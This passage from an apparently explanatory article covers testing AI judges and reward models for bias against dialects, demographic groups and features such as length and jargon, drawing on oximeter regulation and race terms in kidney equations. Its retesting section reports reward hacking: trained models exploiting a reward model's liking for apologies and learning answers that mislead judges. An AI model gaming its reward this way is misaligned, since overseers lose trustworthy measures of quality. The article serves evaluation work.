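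The standardized gap shows how often an attribute will lower an answer's rank. For example, two reward models might both score dialect answers 0.41 too low, one with a within-prompt spread of 2 and the other with a spread of 0.5. If the scores are roughly normal, and dialect and standard answers are equally good on average, the dialect answer in a random pair of one dialect and one standard answer will get the higher score 44% of the time with the first model and 28% with the second.

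Averaging raw gaps over several models can reverse a result. Yang compared scores for text fragments found only in Standard American English with scores for fragments found only in Indian English. The average raw gap across ten reward models was +0.11, in favor of Standard American English. But one model with a wide scale, Skywork's Gemma 27B, had a gap of +2.15. When each gap was divided by its model's spread, the average was −0.03, slightly in favor of Indian English.

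Dividing by one number per model assumes that scores spread about equally for every prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a reward model score 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the distribution of scores differed between prompts. They replace each answer's score with the share of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order leaves this percentile unchanged.

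A tester could report, for example, that the standard version of an answer scores higher than 62% of the reference answers and the dialect version scores higher than 55%, a gap of 7 points. Balashankar and colleagues give an error bound which implies that, with 100 reference answers, every percentile for a prompt is within about 14 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The method needs many answers per prompt, and it cannot detect a gap between two versions that both score higher than every reference answer.

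### What the published tests measured

Four studies of reward models show why these distinctions matter. Three have appeared in earlier sections. The fourth is by Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, an earlier paper by the researcher who wrote *The Dialect Tax*. The studies use different signs, different references and different kinds of comparison:

| Test | Both scores under one prompt? | A positive value means | Reference |
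|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Yes | More correct choices in dialect | Existing labels, assumed to survive translation |
| Mire and colleagues, translated answers | No | Standard version scored higher | Assumed gap of zero |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written texts | Yes, an empty prompt | Standard version scored higher | Assumed gap of zero |
| Mire and colleagues, mirroring | Yes | Answer in the prompt's dialect scored higher | Assumed gap of zero |
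| Yang, whole problems | No | Standard version scored higher | Assumed gap of zero |
| Yang, single fragments | Yes | Standard fragments scored higher | Assumed gap of zero |
| Elle | Yes | No negative values; 1 is a perfect match | Survey answers |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Yes | Altered answer scored higher | Human choices |

### Dialect

Mire and colleagues' accuracy test comes closest to the method for prompt-defined groups. For each of 1,843 translated prompts, every reward model compared two answers in the same dialect, so the constants cancel. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

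The reference labels came partly from human choices and partly from pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Nobody rated the pairs again after translation, even though translation can change one answer more than the other. In one example, the translation rules altered many spellings in the better answer, a long refusal to reveal someone's phone PIN, but left the worse answer, "1234", unchanged.

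The other tests by Mire and colleagues compare White Mainstream English texts with African American Language versions. On translated answers, all 17 reward models favored the White Mainstream English version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. These results match neither of the tests with a fixed prompt, so the prompt's dialect apparently changed along with the answer's. Some of the gap may therefore come from prompt-specific constants that training does not determine.

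The mirroring test avoids this problem by holding the prompt fixed. It takes the score of the answer that matches the prompt's dialect and subtracts the score of the answer that doesn't. The effect sizes were −0.34 to −0.85 for prompts in African American Language and +0.39 to +0.96 for standard prompts, so every model favored the standard answer in both cases.

An effect size from a paired test is usually the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, not by the within-prompt spread. A tiny penalty applied to every answer would give a very large effect size, so these figures show that the preference was consistent but not how large it was.

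The results were different for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. Six models significantly favored the standard version, nine favored African American Language and two favored neither. Awkward translation may explain part of the difference, since student speakers of the dialect rated texts from one of the two translation tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But reward models don't normally score tweets with an empty prompt, so the results for human-written texts are inconclusive too.

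Mire and colleagues also correlated texts' scores with how closely the texts resembled African American Language. A negative correlation means that scores fall as the text becomes more dialectal, so the model disfavors the dialect. This interpretation is correct in their table's caption but reversed in one sentence of the paper.

Yang's main test compared scores for the same correct answer under a problem written in either dialect. Of the eight reward models with a significant gap, five favored Standard American English and three favored African American English. Averaged over all ten models, the gap was:

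| Task | Average gap | Scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard American English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | Neither, statistically |
| Logic | −0.08 | African American English |
| Planning | −0.14 | African American English |

These averages use raw scores, so the models with the widest scales count most. The gap also changed sign between two related reward models from the research institute Ai2. It was +0.41 for the one built on a base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for the one built on the version trained to follow instructions.

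A gap of zero is a more plausible assumption here than in most tests, because the answer is correct and identical in both cases. But the two scores belong to different prompts, so the +0.41 gap does not represent a 60% preference. A reward model could predict every human choice perfectly and still produce this gap. If training leaves the gap undetermined, we would expect its sign to be unstable, but the instability doesn't prove that this is the cause.

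Yang's test of single fragments kept the prompt fixed by using each fragment as the whole answer to the same question, about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average than those found only in standard texts. But the fragments were not matched in meaning. "Calculate" and "regardless" are strange answers to that question in any dialect, and people, too, might well prefer "lil" or "wanna".

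### Demographic groups

Elle asked whose opinions seven reward models matched best. The groups here are groups of people, not of prompts or answers. For each multiple-choice survey question, Elle scored every option and converted the scores into shares:

share of option i = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₖ))

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the constant for the question cancels in the same way. Elle then measured how close these shares were to the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center.

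The closeness of the match depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.05 for groups defined by US citizenship. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group had little effect. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

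This study has a human reference, but the missing unit is still a problem. A reward model whose scores span a narrow range gives every option nearly the same share, so it appears aligned with any group whose opinions are evenly spread. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and group A splits 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% while group B splits 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. A reward model that scores all four options equally would have an alignment of 0.97 with group A and 0.70 with group B, even though it favors no opinion. The models rank the groups in a similar order, which could partly reflect how divided each group is. Rescaling each model's scores to the same spread within each prompt would make the models comparable, and a baseline model with equal scores would show how much of the order comes from this effect.

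Survey answers may also be the wrong reference, because they record what people think, while a reward model predicts which answer people want from an assistant. Someone with a firm political view may still prefer an assistant that doesn't share it.

### Length, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that the correct gap is often not zero. They used matched pairs to test four reward models trained on the same preference data.

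The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. A tester who assumed that 50% was right would have missed this bias. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For lists, the models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so the same tester would have wrongly found a severe bias.

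The human shares for jargon and length come from about 90 pairs each, after excluding ties and split votes, so they are uncertain by 8 to 10 points. Three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, rated the vagueness pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer, and kept the better answer as the preferred one. They did this separately for each feature, with 500 to 1,000 new pairs. The average changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

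| Feature | Preference for the altered version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the models' overall preference moved closer to people's, but the models disagreed with people on nearly as many individual pairs as before. This can happen because a reward model can favor longer answers as often as people do, but in different pairs. With lists and flattery, the models had not favored the altered version more than people did, so pushing them away from it could only widen the difference. The estimates suggest that the difference did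 widen, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the formula treats the scores before and after retraining as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

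These percentages count a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 3. Averaging σ(D) instead would show how strongly the reward models preferred each version, and the tester could compare that average with the share of raters who chose that version.

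## What to do when a judge fails

When a judge fails in one group, the tester has four main options. The table lists them in rough order of initial cost.

| Option | Evidence that favors it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the judge only where it passed | Users can easily identify the groups that passed and can manage without scores for the rest | Some answers get no score |
| Send the failing group to human raters | The group is small, or the judge's errors in it are widely scattered | The cost recurs with every new answer |
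| Adjust the scores | The bias is similar throughout the group and at every level of quality | Every answer needs a reliable group label |
| Retrain the judge | Several groups fail, or the cause is a feature that the developer can vary in training data | Scores may change in every group, so all groups need a new test |

A judge's documentation could list the languages, dialects and answer lengths on which the judge passed, much like the statement on skin tones that FDA proposes for oximeter labels. According to MedTech Dive, FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate oximeters already on sale. Developers could likewise evaluate judges already in use.

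If people score one group and the judge scores the other, any bias in the judge's scores becomes a gap between the groups. In the earlier example with 800 items, the judge's bias in group A was +0.05, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, so sending group B to human raters would bring the gap within the limit of 0.20. If the judge had instead scored group A 0.25 points too high and group B correctly, sending group B to human raters would not have helped.

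Adding a constant to a group's scores can remove a steady bias, but it cannot reduce the scatter in the judge's errors. If the errors vary twice as much in group B as in group A, they will still do so after the adjustment.

Retraining on rewritten answers clearly reduced some reward models' biases, but not others. Putting scored examples in the judge's prompt takes fewer resources than retraining. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 examples, and its agreement with people improved only slightly.

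### Adjusting scores with the Bridge model

Bridge, the regression model of Maia Polo and colleagues, can correct a judge's scores as well as find its biases. The correction has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either from the model's own token probabilities or by running it many times. The researchers used 50 runs.
2. Convert those probabilities into a single number, L. For a pass or fail judge, L is the log-odds of a pass.
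3. Using answers that people have rated, fit the human scores to L and to text properties X. The corrected score is (L − γX) / β, where γ is the judge's bias for each property and β is its scale relative to people's.

Suppose β is 1, γ is −0.8 for dialect answers, and people are equally likely to pass or fail an answer with a corrected score of 0. If the judge gives a dialect answer a 50% chance of passing, L is 0 and the corrected score is 0.8. The model then predicts a 69% chance that a person would pass the answer.

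Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,780 human-graded answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the correction to 20 to 320 human labels and tested it on held-out data. Averaged over the judges, the corrected scores predicted human ratings more accurately than the raw scores and gave better-calibrated probabilities. The researchers show these gains in charts without stating their size.

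These gains are weak evidence that Bridge can fix a differential bias, because they came from a version with γ set to zero, which applies the same correction to every group. Adding text properties sometimes improved predictions further, but most of the gain came without them.

Estimating the γ terms also takes far more data. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench data (fewer than 300 answers), the method found only 14% of the biases that were significant in the full data, and with half the data it found 60%.

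The model can also attribute a bias to the wrong property. When Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to penalize headers, the estimated penalty was −1.0 for headers and −3.1 for lists. The judge may have penalized lists more, and in that case a tester who knew only the instruction would have corrected for headers instead. The researchers stress that their estimates show associations, not causes.

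Adjusting a judge's scores based on its reputation can make them less accurate. All six judges gave length less credit than people did on both datasets, although many researchers expect judges to overrate long answers. Subtracting points for length would therefore have increased the error.

### Separate data for fitting and testing

As with the oximeter rule on calibration data, a tester should not use the answers that determined an adjustment to test the adjusted judge.

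In the 800-item example, the judge scored group B 0.30 points too low relative to group A. If the tester adds 0.30 to every score in group B, the measured gap in those 800 items becomes exactly zero, whether or not the adjustment works on new answers. The problem gets worse as the adjustment includes more terms. Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 text properties. Fitting 47 properties to 160 labels would appear to explain about 30% of the variation even if the labels were pure noise.

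The new test should use new prompts, since answers to the same prompt share errors. It also needs more items than a test of a judge with no gap, because the 0.30 adjustment is an estimate, uncertain by ±0.11, and the adjusted judge probably still has a small gap. With 337 items per group, the adjusted judge would pass about 66% of the time, not 80%. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 476 items per group.

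### What happened to race in kidney equations

Adjusting by group is controversial when the groups are made up of people, as in kidney medicine. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. A 1999 study found that Black participants had more creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. Its equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21, and an equation published in 2009 multiplied it by 1.159.

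*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes the weaknesses of this adjustment. The 1999 study suggested that Black people have more muscle on average, but the research it cited had biased samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Study staff had assigned race by skin color and counted Hispanic and Asian participants as White. The multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. In the United States, Black people have two to four times the rate of kidney failure of White people, and the multiplier could delay their care by raising their estimated kidney function.

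Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the 2009 equation with two alternatives in 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error, as the estimate minus the measured value, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface:

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Size of the gap |
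|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| Same equation, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| New equation fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

The race term more than halved the gap between the groups. Deleting it put almost all the error on Black patients. Refitting the equation without race split the error between the groups without shrinking the gap, and the split depended on how many Black people were in the fitting data. A judge refitted without group labels would behave similarly. If its gap is 0.30 and group B makes up 10% of the fitting data, a shared correction leaves a bias of +0.03 in group A and −0.27 in group B.

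The study also shows why an adjustment should be tested on new data. The 2009 equation had no bias in either group in the data used to develop it, and the gap of 3.2 appeared only in new data. Differences in how studies measured GFR could explain part of each group's bias, but correcting for them did not change the gap.

All three equations were imprecise for individuals. In both groups, 85 to 90% of each equation's estimates were within 30% of the measured value, so at least one person in ten had a larger error.

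A task force of two US kidney organizations recommended that all US laboratories adopt the new equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The European laboratory federation instead kept the 2009 equation but stopped reporting separate values for Black people, as *CYSTATIN C* notes.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation led to the same treatment advice for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. The new equation is projected to remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The gap of 3.2 means the old equation's advice was only roughly equal, though closer to equal than the advice from either alternative.

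A better measurement may partly resolve the dispute. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and its level is less related to race. Inker and colleagues found that equations using creatinine and cystatin C without race were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had a smaller gap between Black and non-Black participants. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of such combined equations, some with a race term, and found the same average bias in both groups, though the estimate for Black participants was uncertain by more than 4 units in either direction.

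### Should a judge's user adjust scores by group?

The kidney data support arguments both for and against adjusting by group. An adjustment can remove much of a group's average error, and ignoring group labels does not remove that error. But the user needs a label for every answer, and the same correction will not suit everyone in the group.

The earlier judge scored strongly marked dialect 0.5 points too low and mild dialect 0.1 too low. Adding the average shortfall of 0.3 points to every dialect answer would leave strongly marked dialect 0.2 too low and make mild dialect 0.2 too high. Standard English answers that a detector mistakes for dialect would also gain 0.3 points, and writers may learn to imitate the dialect for the bonus. The law can also be an obstacle, since the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race, color, religion, sex or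 national origin.

Adjusting scores is easier to defend for attributes such as length, format or source model, which the user can read from the text or the records. If the groups are communities of people, sending answers to human raters is safer. A user who needs only a group's pass rate can correct that rate without changing the scores of individual answers.

Users of a judge can also look for a counterpart to cystatin C, a second measure whose errors do not depend on the group. For a programming answer, this could be whether the code passes its tests.

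### When to test again

FDA's draft lists changes to an oximeter that are likely to require a new submission. Each has a counterpart for a judge:

| Change to an oximeter | Change to a judge |
|---|---|
| The algorithm that calculates saturation | A new model version |
| The inputs to that algorithm | A new prompt, rubric or model answer |
| The sensor | A new way of extracting or shortening the text |
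| The patient population | New languages, topics or models writing the answers |

Manufacturers may not need another clinical study if they don't change the optics, signal processing or algorithm. US law also lets them agree with FDA in advance on a plan for future changes, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. A judge's user could similarly decide in advance which tests to run after each kind of update.

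For a new model version or prompt, much of the retest needs no new human ratings. The reference score R cancels when the tester compares the two versions on the same answers:

(J(new) − R) − (J(old) − R) = J(new) − J(old)

The tester can measure how an update changes the gap by running both versions on thousands of unrated answers. Suppose the old version had a gap of −0.04 ± 0.08, and the new one lowers group B's scores by another 0.05 ± 0.01 relative to group A's. The new gap is −0.09 ± 0.08, which is still within a limit of 0.20. This method works only if the kinds of answers have not changed. No one should keep revising a prompt until it passes on the same rated answers, because the prompt is then being fitted to those answers.

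### Retesting a reward model after training

A reward model needs a new test after a developer uses it to train another model, even if the reward model itself has not changed. Training favors high-scoring answers, including some that score high because the reward model overrates them.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers can turn random error into bias. Suppose a reward model's errors average zero in both group A and group B, so a test on ordinary answers finds no gap in average error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 in both. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers to each prompt, the reward model overrates the kept answers by an average of about 0.6 points in group A and 1.8 in group B.

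Training can also produce answers that were rare or absent in the first test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the model in training then exploited. If a reward model overrates such answers by 2 points, they add 0.02 points to its bias when they make up 1% of the test, and 2 points once every answer contains an apology.

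In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an ordinary test of a judge predicts what happens when the judge is used in training. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters and trained smaller judges to imitate it. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only a little more than judges that did not. The researchers then used each judge to train other models.

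When the training judge did not reason, its scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall. When the training judge did reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but largely because the trained models had learned to produce answers that misled both judges. A retest therefore needs human raters even if it uses a stronger AI judge.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning judges did better on validation tasks but often did worse in training. The studies disagree about which judges train better models, but in both, the fixed test poorly predicted how judges would perform in training. *CriticHack* (2026) found a similar problem in a reward model that scores robots from images. The model's overall accuracy did not reveal its errors on the cases that training amplified.

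To retest a reward model, the tester can give the same prompts to the trained model and its starting version at several points during training. The tester then compares the trained model's predicted and actual win rates in each group, as in the earlier test for groups of prompts.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes refitting the reward model while the language model is being trained. The method reuses the original human comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the language model has become more likely to write. It produced better language models on summarization and chatbot tasks without new human labels. The reward model can learn little about answers unlike any in the original comparisons, so it must still be tested on new ratings after refitting.

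### What a test report should state

Gerke recommends a 13-item list by Abu-Arafeh and colleagues (2016) for reporting Bland-Altman studies. Adapted to judges, it becomes:

| Item in the medical list | What to report for a judge |
|---|---|
| 1. Acceptance limits set in advance | Limits for differential bias and for single answers, with reasons and the date set |
| 2. Structure of the data | Group definitions, and numbers of prompts, answers and raters |
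| 3. Repeatability | How well the judge and the raters each agree with themselves |
| 4. Plots and checks for patterns | Differences plotted separately for each group |
| 5. Transformations | Any score adjustment and the data used to fit it |
| 6. Bias | Bias in each group and the gap between each pair of groups |
| 7. Precision of the bias | 95% intervals for those biases and gaps |
| 8. Limits of agreement | Limits for each group or, on short scales, the share of answers off by one point or more |
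| 9. Precision of the limits | 95% intervals for the limits |
| 10. Width of the measurement range | The spread of quality in each group |
| 11. Variance between and within subjects | Variance between prompts and between answers to the same prompt |
| 12. Software | Analysis code, judge version, full prompt and settings |
| 13. Assumptions about distributions | Whether the intervals assume normal differences |

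A simple check for item 10 is to randomly pair the judge's scores with the reference scores within a group. If this barely increases the spread of the differences, the answers in that group are too similar in quality to test the judge well. When Gerke mismatched two readers' measurements 1,000 times, the standard deviation of the differences was always at least 7.12, compared with 1.21 for the correct pairs.

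Other lists in Gerke's review add the reasons for the sample size, the choice of horizontal axis and conflicts of interest. A report on a judge should also give the number of refusals in each group, the verdict for every comparison, including verdicts of "not shown", and the changes that would require a new test.

Publishing a checklist may not be enough. Gerke cites a study of two journals whose reporting of statistics did not improve after they published advice on it. Benchmark organizers and buyers of judges could require these items before accepting a judge.
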